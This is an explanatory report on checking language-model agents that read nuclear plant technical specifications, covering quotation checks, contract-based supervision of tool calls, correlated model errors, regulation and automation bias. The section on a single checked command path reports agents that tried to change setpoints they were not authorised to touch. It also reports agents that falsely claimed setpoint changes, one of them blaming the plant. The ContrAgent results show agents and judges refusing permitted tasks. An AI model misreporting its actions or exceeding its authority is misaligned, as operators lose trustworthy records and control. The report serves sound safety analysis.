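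The program needs a register of the current version of every page for each unit, with a digital fingerprint of each file. It rejects any page whose fingerprint is not in the register. This check catches superseded pages, pages from other plants and the generic standard. It does not catch mistakes in the register itself, such as a new amendment entered a day late.

The right page can also contain the wrong unit's value. In an older NRC copy, one page of a Farley table of safety system setpoints gives 28% for Unit 1 after its steam generators were replaced and 25% for Unit 2 before the replacement. Only footnotes distinguish the two values.

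### Fetching by section number

A similarity search for the containment temperature limit could return several texts that resemble the licence. Southern Nuclear's *Evaluation of the Proposed Change* is part of the Farley operator's application to change what the crew must do when the temperature exceeds 120°F. Its attachments include clean copies of the revised pages, which look like licensed text but have no force unless the NRC approves them. Another proposal, in an NRC file on containment isolation valves, would extend a completion time from 4 hours to as much as 7 days. The bases could also be mistaken for technical specifications, although the opening page of Farley's, in NRC's *Bases*, states that they are not part of them.

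Fetching sections by number avoids most of these texts. The program looks up "containment average air temperature" in a reviewed index, finds Section 3.6.5 and fetches the whole section, including its notes, from the registered file. It also fetches the general rules, which trainees are expected to apply along with the specific limiting condition, according to NRC training material.

The program should put the governing text in the prompt every time instead of leaving the agent to decide when to search. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested four language models on questions about a real air-handling plant at a Korean research institute. When the plant's documents were available through a search tool, the models used the tool in only 21 of 108 trials and scored an average of 0.60. When the prompt included a prepared description of the plant, the average was 0.78. The description stated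 many of the answers, so the difference may be smaller for harder questions.

Fetching a section by number fails if the program picks the wrong number. If the operator meant the temperature of the water in the containment sump, the program would fetch the air temperature limit instead, and every later check could still pass. Showing the section title above the answer gives the operator a chance to notice the error.

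### Matching the words and numbers

The agent must return a quotation with its answer. Code compares the quotation with the fetched section character by character, ignoring only spacing and line breaks. A quotation that gave 112°F instead of 120°F, or dropped a "not", would fail this check. Every number in the answer must also appear in the quotation, the plant data or the program's own calculations.

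The check depends on the program selecting the right document. In the Idaho test that gave 55 psig for Farley instead of 54, the number matched the passage the search had returned.

Checking quotations also depends on a clean file. In the NRC copy of the Farley setpoint table, the sign in front of 28% has become an asterisk, and the one in front of 27.6% has become ">-". A quotation could match this file exactly without showing whether the value is a minimum or a maximum. The plant would need to use its original electronic file or a transcription proofread against it.

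An agent can quote the text exactly and still misapply it. It might compare the 120°F limit with a single thermometer's reading when the limit applies to the average, or quote a sentence without the note that suspends it. It could also quote a note that has expired. Southern Nuclear's application included a request to remove such a note from Farley's temperature limit. Until the NRC issued a new page, the note remained in the current licensed text, so a quotation from it would pass both the revision check and the character check even though the note no longer had any effect.

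### Evaluating the limit with plant data

To catch a misapplied quotation, the program needs the section's logic as code, which people have converted and reviewed in advance. If the limit applies in Modes 1 to 4, the central condition is:

`limit not met = (mode is 1, 2, 3 or 4) AND (average temperature > 120°F)`

Suppose four thermometers read 119.0, 120.2, 121.8 and 124.6°F. Their average is 121.4°F, so Unit 1 does not meet the limit. An agent that used only the first thermometer would answer that the unit meets the limit, and the code would detect the contradiction.

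The code first has to check that the readings are recent, physically possible and consistent with one another. If three thermometers read 121.5, 121.9 and 122.3°F and a fourth is stuck at 60°F, the average falls to 106.4°F, and the limit appears to be met. A check that accepted anything between 50 and 200°F would miss the fault, but comparing the thermometers would reveal it. Neither check would detect a calibration error that made all four read 2°F too low.

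An error in the converted logic would also go undetected. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to convert written manuals into formal rules. One model translates the manual, and another writes test cases from it and labels each as compliant or not. Code checks the rules against the labelled cases, and a third model helps settle disagreements. Anand and colleagues caution that agreement does not prove the rules capture every requirement. For instance, if both models overlooked the same note, the test cases would not reveal the omission.

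*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports a similar limitation for dialysis machines, where a converted requirement can pass some of its tests and still miss part of the intended meaning. The method also had to approximate "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" using only the machine's current state. At a nuclear plant, such an approximation could turn a continuous action into a single check.

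### Calculating the deadline

The times in this example are assumed because Southern Nuclear's application would change the required actions. The crew has 8 hours to bring the temperature back within the limit. If the crew does not, the unit must be in Mode 3 within 6 hours and in Mode 5 within 36 hours, both counted from the end of the 8 hours.

If the senior operator determines at 03:30 that the unit does not meet the limit, the crew has until 11:30 to restore the temperature. Otherwise, the unit must be in Mode 3 by 17:30 and in Mode 5 by 23:30 the next day. An agent that added the 6 hours allowed for reaching Mode 3 to the 36 hours allowed for reaching Mode 5 would put the Mode 5 deadline six hours too late.

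In older technical specifications, adding the times is correct. A superseded Farley page in an NRC file gives the crew one hour to close a containment purge valve. If the crew doesn't close it in time, they have "the next 6 hours" to reach hot standby and a further 30 hours to reach cold shutdown, so the deadlines are 1, 7 and 37 hours after the start. An unofficial copy of an operator examination question, *Q32 — Containment Internal Pressure / TS 3.6.1.4*, also includes the word "next". Without that word, a reader could put the hot standby deadline an hour too early. The code has to record which format a plant uses, because the same numbers can give different deadlines.

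Some formal languages for checking procedures cannot express deadlines. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that linear temporal logic, a common choice, constrains the order of events but not the time between them. A checker that used only this logic could confirm that a shutdown followed a failed repair, but not that it happened within 6 hours. To check the deadline, it can use an extended logic with explicit time bounds or, more simply, add the allowed hours to a clock time.

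Calculating the deadline in code prevents arithmetic errors, but not a wrong start time. If someone enters 05:30 instead of 03:30, every deadline is two hours late. The answer should therefore show the start time alongside the deadline.

### Comparing the answers

Finally, the program compares its results with the agent's on four points: the section, whether the unit meets the limit, the required action and the deadline. If any differ, it withholds the agent's answer and shows the operator the text of Section 3.6.5, the current readings and the check that failed.

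When reviewers have converted a limit into code, the code can calculate the answer, and the agent mainly interprets the question and explains the result. The agent's answer also tests the code, because a mismatch may come from a conversion error that the reviewers missed. For text that nobody has converted, only the checks on the document, section and wording are available, so the program should show the quotation without judging whether the plant complies.

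Argonne National Laboratory in the United States used a similar division of work in 2024 to diagnose faults. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, a program called PRO-AID identifies faults from plant data and physical models. A language model then explains the fault in plain language, while a symbolic engine restricts what the model can output. The system diagnosed a faulty sensor at a test facility for sodium-cooled reactor components. This design limits invented explanations, but if PRO-AID identified the wrong fault, the model would still give a clear explanation of it.

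### ContrAgent's results on SOPBench

The best evidence for deterministic checks comes from business procedures. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. Each rule is a "contract" that pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. For example, if a contract requires approval before any refund and sets a maximum of $42, ContrAgent blocks a proposed refund of $50. A language model helps write the contracts and people review them, but the checking itself uses no language model.

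The researchers tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, the customer-service benchmark spelled without a hyphen. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks in each of seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
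| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

The second model was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked so much permitted work that the agent was of little use. Putting the procedure in the prompt also made the agent refuse permitted tasks, especially when there were many rules. On tasks with at least ten constraints, this approach had a success rate of 18%, compared with 100% for ContrAgent. On the simplest tasks, with one or two constraints, it did better than ContrAgent, with 87% against 78%.

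A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reached 45% safety with the procedure in its prompt. With the same model, ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98%, although its success rate fell to 68%. A plant that has to run a small model on its own computers could still block forbidden actions reliably, but would get less useful work from the agent.

Xiao and colleagues attribute two of ContrAgent's shortfalls to the agent. In healthcare, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not retry after a blocked call. In the university tasks, where safety was 83%, the agent made a permitted change to a target, but the benchmark's scoring could not distinguish it from the forbidden one.

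When MENTOR blocks an agent's call, it suggests a permitted next step so that the agent doesn't get stuck. In its example, company rules require an agent to check the distance before booking a trip. If the agent tries to book first, MENTOR blocks the booking and directs the agent to the distance check. It also stops the agent from ending the task before making a required booking. In the nuclear example, the program could similarly report the note missing from the agent's quotation and let the agent try once more before withholding the answer.

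Missing contracts are a more serious problem for ContrAgent than incorrect inputs to its checks. The researchers replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents from 23 models had broken the rules, and the contracts caught 75.1% of them. Correcting the most influential input would have raised this only to 75.4%. No contract covered most of the remaining violations. At a nuclear plant, a note that had not been converted into a contract would leave the same kind of gap.

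For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts caught only 54.7% of 95 recorded violations, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% safety in the live test. The two results may differ because the recorded agents already had the procedure and mostly broke its subtler rules, which the contracts were less likely to cover. If so, a plant that tested its checks on obvious violations would overestimate how many of an agent's actual errors the checks would catch.

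The team also has a commercial interest in the results. Two of the three researchers list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and ContrAgent began as a version of that company's software. People had already reviewed the contracts used in the tests, so the results do not show how well automatic conversion would work.

### Releasing one step at a time

Unlike looking up a single limit, following a procedure requires an agent to complete steps in order. Schabert and Peters had a program release each step only after the agent reported on the previous one. This almost eliminated cases in which the agent reached the correct answer without following the procedure. The share of runs in which the agent called at least half of the expected tools rose from 76–95% to 95–99%, depending on the model.

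Releasing steps one at a time made agents less likely to skip most of a procedure, but it did not ensure that they did everything in each step. With this method, the share of runs that called every expected tool fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. A control room version would need a separate check, from plant data, that each step had taken effect before it released the next one.

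Releasing steps one by one would also make an agent carry out a badly written step more consistently. Schabert and Peters found that poorly specified steps led to consistent but wrong execution. At Robinson, releasing the steps of GP-004 one by one would not have prevented the second fire, because the procedure did not contain the necessary caution.

### A single checked path for commands

If an agent can change setpoints, the plant also needs a check between the agent and the controls. In live tests on the Korean air-handling plant, Joo and Kim sent every command from the agent through one program. In order, the program checked:

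- whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint in that run
- whether the new value was in the permitted range
- whether a person had recently changed anything
- whether the change met the plant's limits on step size, hourly and cumulative change, and waiting time

The program then wrote the new value, read it back from the plant and recorded the command. It recorded refused commands as well.

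The agents sent 61 commands to this program in 14 runs, and it refused 25. Nine would have exceeded the cumulative limit and one the step limit. The other 15 were for a setpoint that the agent could not change in that run. The researchers had not told the agents which setpoint they could change, so some refusals were to be expected. Of these 15 commands, 11 were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documents advise adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint, so an agent following that advice could still exceed its authority.

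The agents brought the temperature or humidity into the target range in 12 of the 14 runs, and every setpoint change went through the program. In at least four runs, however, an agent reported changes it had never made. One agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. It later attributed the unchanged setpoint to the plant. Joo and Kim conclude that the program's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened.

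The program could not check whether a command was the right response to the situation. A nuclear version could block the agent from opening a valve not listed for the current step, but if the agent had chosen the wrong procedure, the list would be wrong too.

### What remains after several checks

Layered checks can reduce the share of wrong answers. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent misreads 2% of questions and a check catches 95% of the misreadings. In 10,000 questions, the agent makes 200 errors and the check misses 10, so 0.1% of the questions end with a wrong answer. A second check that independently catches 95% of the remaining errors would leave one wrong answer in about 20,000 questions.

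The error rate can be much higher in difficult cases than on average. If 100 of the 10,000 questions involve adverse containment conditions, and all 10 missed errors are among them, 10% of the answers in those conditions are wrong. The second check would not help if it missed the same errors, for example because both checks used setpoints from the same faulty conversion. A plant should therefore measure each check separately on the difficult cases and count how often two checks miss the same error.

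Checks also reject correct answers. If the check in this example wrongly rejects 1% of the 9,800 correct answers, it withholds 98 of them along with the 190 errors it catches, so about a third of the withheld answers are correct. At a false rejection rate of 5%, that share would be 72%, and crews might start to ignore the warnings.

### Why a second model may repeat the error

A second language model is easier to add as a check than reviewed code, because nobody has to convert the text into code first. But it may repeat the first model's mistake, because both may have learned an older value of a limit from similar training text or read the same damaged page.

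In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged another's answers, it accepted the wrong answers they shared.

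Having a model check its own answers adds a further risk. In tests with medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when the source of each answer was hidden. Stronger models can also make errors that are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that they tend to build consistent arguments on an early mistake, while weaker models more often contradict themselves. An agent that started with the wrong containment pressure could give a coherent account of every later step.

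A different kind of AI judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two kinds tended to make errors in the same places.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested three recent models from different companies as judges. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, so a second model from another company could catch many errors that the first one missed.

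However, even a small overlap can matter when errors are rare. Suppose two models each misread 200 of 10,000 questions. If their errors were independent, both would misread about 4 of the same questions. If 20% of the questions misread by either model were misread by both, the overlap would be about 67. The judges also differed in strictness. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated untriggered conditions as requirements. A judge with this tendency might reject a correct answer because the crew had not carried out a "response not obtained" action, even though the expected response had occurred.

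*Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating a reviewing agent's output as evidence for a human reviewer, not as verification. A second model in the chain of checks could flag a missing note or an ambiguous question for the operator, but it should not be able to overrule a failed check.

### Emergency departures and failed sensors

The main objection to a rigid check is that it could be wrong when the crew most needs to act. A program that enforced the technical specifications without exception could block a departure from them that 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows in an emergency. It could also reject a correct answer because a sensor had failed.

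The checks can avoid blocking the crew if they apply only to what the agent says or does. They should have no connection to the operators' controls. If the senior operator approves a departure, the crew acts as it would without an agent. Joo and Kim's check on recent changes by a person is useful here because it can keep an agent from reversing what the crew has just done.

The chain can confirm that a permitted action appears in the text it searched, but it cannot establish that none exists anywhere in the licence. The agent should therefore list in its answer the actions it found and the sections it searched, and leave the decision on a departure from the licence to the operator.

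When sensors fail, the program needs to be able to return "cannot determine" as well as "verified" and "withheld". ContrAgent's contracts offer a way to identify this case because they distinguish a failed assumption, such as missing or invalid data, from a violation by the agent. But by default, ContrAgent blocks the call either way. It can also keep a result that breaks an assumption from reaching the agent.

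Hiding an unusual reading would be dangerous in a control room. Suppose three thermometers in the containment read about 119°F and the fourth reads 160°F. The average of all four is about 129°F, which appears to exceed the unit's limit, but the average of the first three appears to meet it. The fourth thermometer may be faulty, or it may be next to a steam leak. The program should show all four readings and both averages, state that it cannot determine whether the unit meets the limit, and open Section 3.6.5 and the alarm response procedure.

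Heat, steam and power failures make instruments less reliable, so the agent would answer "cannot determine" most often during serious accidents. The crew would then get the least help from the agent when time was shortest, and would still need enough practice to work from the approved text alone.

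## Current use in plants and the duties of licensed operators

As of October 2026, language model tools in US plants do less than the agent in the Farley example. They mostly find and summarise documents for engineers and other staff, who decide what to do with the results. Several vendors plan to bring their tools closer to the control room, where particular people are legally responsible for following the procedures and technical specifications.

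### NIVA, the industry's shared assistant

In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026), a California software company, announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the North American nuclear fleet after a six-month pilot. The company developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates plants and collects reports of their mishaps; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association. These three industry bodies chose the company through a competition, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

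NIVA has two assistants. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions and links its answers to source records. The Operating Experience Assistant finds reports of past events similar to the user's problem, even when the wording differs. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) lists the Knowledge Assistant's sources as NRC regulatory guides and NUREG reports, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI technical reports.

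These documents apply to many plants, so they do not include any plant's licensed text, but they may well include the generic version, because the standard technical specifications and their bases are NUREG reports. An engineer at Farley who asked for the containment's design pressure could therefore get the generic 55 psig, as in the Idaho test, with a link that appears to confirm it.

NIVA finds passages with FERMI, a family of search models trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. Atomic Canyon argues that FERMI finds the right record where a general-purpose tool or a keyword search would not. The Idaho tests of 2025 give some reason to doubt this, because all three models that wrote the answers scored lower with an Atomic Canyon search model than with plain word matching. The company may have improved its search since then, but it does not appear to have published error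 rates for NIVA.

Austin (2026) presented the pilot at an NRC symposium in March, in slides titled *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, and marked all the screenshots as unverified output. The slides also describe a third assistant, for troubleshooting, which would help staff plan what to do about a degraded component. Austin's schedule put this assistant in the second quarter of 2026, but in August Atomic Canyon expected to start a pilot later in the year.

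The troubleshooting assistant would bring NIVA closer to the technical specifications. An engineer planning a pump repair needs to know the completion time, but the published list of NIVA's sources does not include any plant's licensed text. NEI Magazine, a trade publication unconnected with the institute, expects the assistant to guide plant operators step by step through equipment questions, with citations they can check before acting.

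### Tools that read a plant's own documents

Atomic Canyon's other main product, Neutron, can search a station's own licensing basis, procedures and maintenance history. In November 2024, the company announced Neutron's installation at Diablo Canyon in California. According to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, the goal was to cut document searches from hours to seconds, using software that turns scanned pages into text.

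NEI Magazine reports that the Diablo Canyon collection has over 2 billion pages. If the scanning software got a number or a condition wrong on one page in 10,000, over 200,000 pages would contain errors. The magazine also claims that field tests at the plant proved the models could work without dangerous errors, but it gives no results.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*, Southern Nuclear, which operates Farley, built its own agents with Microsoft Copilot. Nuclearn, an Arizona company, sells Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with operator logs, procedures and design documents to help staff diagnose faults and manage alarms in real time. In July, Nuclearn (2026) reported that several plants were using it and responding to alarms significantly faster, but gave no figures.

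In August, Nuclearn (2026) announced a joint project with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators. GSE will give instructors AI tools to write scenarios, summarise a crew's performance and set quizzes. Nuclearn plans to use simulator data in its own products, and Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) lists operator decision support among those products.

GSE's chief executive promised that training would stay aligned with approved procedures, but instructors would have to check the automated summaries to ensure that it did. If a crew stopped safety injection during training using the normal setpoints in adverse containment conditions, and the summary marked the decision as correct, the crew could repeat the mistake in a real accident, even with no agent advising them.

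IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that AI had been offered for use in operations at nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year and accepted at most of them. These figures, which Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes, do not show how many people at each plant use the tools or what they use them for. Nuclearn counts more than 65 US partners, but these include NuScale, which is developing new reactors.

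IEEE Spectrum added that NIVA and Nuclearn's language models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". This seems right if "operations" means the controls. The claim is harder to apply to Equipment AI, which uses procedures to help staff interpret alarms, because an alarm can be the first sign that a plant no longer meets a limiting condition.

No vendor appears to offer a language model tool for carrying out emergency procedures, or for deciding during an event whether a plant meets its technical specifications. Nuclearn's planned decision support could come closest, but the company has not said which decisions it would support.

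### The people who must decide

Under 10 CFR 50.54, a licensed operator must be at the controls of a fuelled reactor at all times. A senior operator must also be in the control room whenever the reactor is in a mode above cold shutdown. The standard technical specifications give command of the control room to the shift supervisor. Each operator must follow the NRC's rules as a condition of their personal licence, which the NRC can suspend or revoke. A plant cannot transfer any of these duties to an agent or its vendor.

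Plants also have rules about how closely staff must work from a procedure. For continuous-use procedures, the operator must keep the text open, read each step before doing it and mark it off afterwards. Other procedures only have to be available for reference, and staff may do the simplest tasks from memory. Emergency procedures are normally continuous-use, so an operator who followed an agent's summary of one would break the rule even if the summary was accurate.

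When an agent reports that a pump has failed, the senior operator still has to make the determination. But if the determination comes 90 minutes after the report, an inspector could reasonably ask what happened in between.

### What an NRC inspector would examine

Suppose two pumps are out of service and the crew asks a tool how long it has to repair them. The tool finds the right table but applies the row for one inoperable pump and returns 7 days. Twenty hours later, the next shift realises that LCO 3.0.3 applied and that the reactor should have been in Mode 3 within 7 hours. No case like this appears to be public, but the NRC's usual inspection methods show roughly what would follow.

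The inspector would first use the control room log to establish when the senior operator made the determination and which mode the reactor was in afterwards. Comparing this record with the licensed text would show that the plant had broken its technical specifications, regardless of the tool's output. The plant would also have to send the NRC a written event report within 60 days.

The inspector would then consider whether the plant could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the mistake. The plant would find it hard to argue that the mistake was unforeseeable, because researchers have published examples of models giving wrong plant limits since 2025. The inspector would probably ask whether the plant had approved the tool for completion times, tested it on cases with two failures and trained crews to check its answers. After the Robinson fires, the NRC likewise looked beyond the control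 room and issued a separate finding about training.

The significance of the finding would depend on the added risk. In this example, the reactor ran with both pumps out of service for 13 hours longer than the licence allowed. That would matter more if the pumps supplied emergency cooling than if other equipment could do their job.

The inspector would need the crew's question, the passages the tool retrieved, their revision numbers and the answer to reconstruct the mistake. Ulrich and colleagues point out that moving procedures from paper to software also changes how a plant preserves them as controlled records. A plant that let crews consult an agent would similarly have to decide how to preserve their conversations with it, because asking the same question again might not reproduce the answer.

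### What regulators have published

The NRC does not appear to have issued a rule specifically on language models in control rooms. Its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 describes four levels of use. At Level 1 a machine assists a human decision, and at Level 2 it plays a larger part in it. At Level 3 the machine decides under human supervision, and at Level 4 without human intervention.

NIVA seems to belong at Level 1. An agent that tells a crew whether the plant is within a limit would probably be at Level 2, because the senior operator still decides. But the level also depends on the crew's habits. If the senior operator accepted every answer without checking it, the agent would in practice be making the decisions, as at Level 3.

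Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* reported that the US, British and Canadian regulators were working on joint guidance. In 2024 they published a paper on developing AI systems for nuclear use, in which they consider both the consequences of a failure and how independently the system acts. Under this approach, an agent that reads the criteria for stopping safety injection would need far more scrutiny than one that searches old event reports, even if both only gave advice. The paper sets out considerations for developers and is not binding.

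Primer, a researcher whose team shares its results with the NRC, told Reuters Events that AI should not make decisions with serious consequences and that humans should stay in the loop. Few people in the industry would disagree, but the principle does not specify how often the human has to catch a wrong answer.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Operators may have to catch most of an agent's errors to do better than they would without it. Suppose, for illustration, that operators misread 0.3% of questions when they work from the text alone, while an agent misreads 2%. Operators who rely on the agent have to catch more than 85% of its errors to do better than before. If they catch half, 1% of the final answers are wrong, more than three times the original rate.

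Computer-based procedures without a language model have reduced errors. In a 1995 study for the NRC, Converse had 16 licensed operators work in teams of two at a scaled-down reactor test facility. In simulated accidents, the teams made twice as many errors with paper procedures as with a computerised manual called COPMA-II, although they began to respond sooner with paper. The study did not measure whether operators would notice if the computer gave them the wrong step.

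Studies in other fields have measured people's reliance on computer aids more directly. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

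Experts did better, but not well enough to be the only safeguard. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Licensed operators differ from both groups. They train regularly on their own plant, work in teams and can often compare an answer with several instruments. Radiologists also have to interpret ambiguous images, whereas operators can look up a completion time in a document. Operators may therefore catch more errors than these studies suggest, but nobody appears to have measured how often they notice that a language model has misread a procedure.

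*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a review for Idaho National Laboratory of 41 papers on trust in automation and AI, found conflicting results for risky situations. In some studies, people under high risk relied more on automation than on human teammates. In others, they trusted it less, or checked it more carefully and took longer. The review also found that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear plants affect trust in language models, so it is unclear whether a crew in an emergency would check an agent's answer more or less carefully than usual.

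Plants already use independent verification for important tasks: a second qualified person checks the work without relying on the first person's result. If two operators each independently catch half of an agent's errors, a quarter of the errors remain. But if the second operator only confirms that the first has read the agent's answer correctly, half remain. The second check would add little unless both operators compared the agent's answer with the governing text.

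### Reading the text first or the answer first

Whether an operator catches an agent's mistake can depend on whether they see the agent's answer or the source text first. In the two-pump example, an operator who sees the answer first reads "7 days" and follows the citation to a table row that also gives 7 days, so the citation appears to confirm the answer. To find the mistake, the operator has to notice that the row covers only one inoperable pump.

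An operator who reads the text before seeing the agent's answer looks for a row covering two pumps, finds none, and turns to the general rule. The operator writes down LCO 3.0.3, which requires Mode 3 within 7 hours. If the agent then answers 7 days, the operator can easily see the discrepancy. The operator could still make the same mistake as the agent, but only independently.

*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, compared answering before and after seeing an AI's advice in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer.

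Reading the text first therefore protects the crew from some of the agent's errors, but it can also make the agent less useful for catching the crew's. A plant could reduce this problem by requiring that a second person consult the governing text to resolve every disagreement.

This order also limits how much time an agent can save. The agent can find and open the section in seconds, but the operator still has to read it. When the completion time is 7 days, the crew can easily spare a few extra minutes. In an emergency procedure, where a step can depend on changing readings, it may be better for the agent to show the approved step and the current values without offering an answer.

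### What GAINE would require of a procedure-reading tool

A plant that wanted to use such an agent would need evidence that the software and the crew work well together. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Idaho National Laboratory for choosing tests to provide that evidence. The framework adapts GONUKE, an earlier one that human factors specialists use to evaluate control rooms.

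GAINE divides a system's life into four phases: data, development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, evaluators can verify that the system is built correctly, validate that it works as intended and benchmark it against other versions or systems. Each type of evaluation has an automated form and a human form, which gives 24 kinds of test.

GAINE does not set pass marks, name particular measurements or include an example of a tool that reads procedures. The tests in the table are therefore one way to apply it.

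| Phase | Automated test | Human test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compare every stored page with the plant's controlled file | Operators confirm that the test questions cover rarely used procedures, notes and exceptions |
| Development | Score the agent's readings against answers worked out from the approved text, with difficult conditions reported separately | Experts examine answers that sound plausible but have the wrong scope or condition |
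| Deployment | Run the complete system on simulated events with changing plant readings | Licensed crews use it in a simulator while testers insert wrong answers |
| Monitoring | Repeat the same tests after any change to the model, its instructions or the documents | Reviewers check a sample of real answers against the governing text |

The deployment test with inserted errors would measure the catch rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that crews catch at least 90% of wrong answers, testers would need to see them catch 29 in a row. Crews who knew that some answers were wrong would probably check more carefully than usual, so the rate in daily use could be lower.

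Boring and colleagues cite results from MIRACLE, a small language model that searches NRC documents, to support using both forms of test. Good scores on automated measures did not always mean that the system worked well for its users or that they trusted it. A tool could answer 99% of test questions correctly and still be unsafe if crews stopped checking its answers.

GAINE also allows a "graded approach", in which less risky systems and minor updates need fewer tests. This makes sense for a search tool with a narrow, non-safety use. It is harder to apply to an agent that reads procedures, because the results on SOP-Bench and the spacecraft rules suggest that it may not be obvious which updates are minor. A plant would need to repeat at least the difficult test cases after every update.

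### The industry's case and the AI Now criticism

The industry's main argument for these tools is that plants have more documents than staff can search and are losing the people who know where to look. Jerrold Vincent, a co-founder of Nuclearn, told IEEE Spectrum that AI suits the industry's complex regulations and its management and maintenance systems. Constellation, which has the largest US nuclear fleet, hopes easier access to past operating experience will strengthen operations and help experienced staff pass on what they know.

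The argument is convincing for tasks such as finding a report of a similar pump failure. A search tool may find a report that an engineer would otherwise have missed, and the engineer usually has time to read it before acting. If the tool misses a report, the engineer may be no worse off than without the tool. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the vendors have published goals and general statements about faster work but no controlled measurements.

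In a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra object more broadly to using generative AI to speed up nuclear licensing. They argue that preparing and reviewing safety documents is part of establishing that a plant is safe, and that treating it as paperwork to be generated faster can weaken that work. Their criticism concerns licensing documents, so it is not evidence about how well an agent reads procedures in a control room. But the technical specifications come from the same safety analysis, so a mistake in that analysis could lead to a wrong limit that every crew would then follow.

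NRC staff are using language models in licensing too. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes an NRC tool that helps staff check applications and extract a plant's licensing basis. One sample instruction is to write a one-page summary based on the plant's current technical specifications and its application. Nakanishi stresses that the tool must always assist a person and that it works best with carefully selected documents.

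These precautions address part of Khlaaf and Guerra's concern, but human review at both the plant and the NRC may not be enough if neither reviewer reads the source. Suppose a drafting tool at Farley copies the generic design pressure into an application, and the NRC's tool repeats it in a summary. The plant's engineer and the NRC's reviewer could both approve the number without opening Farley's safety analysis report.
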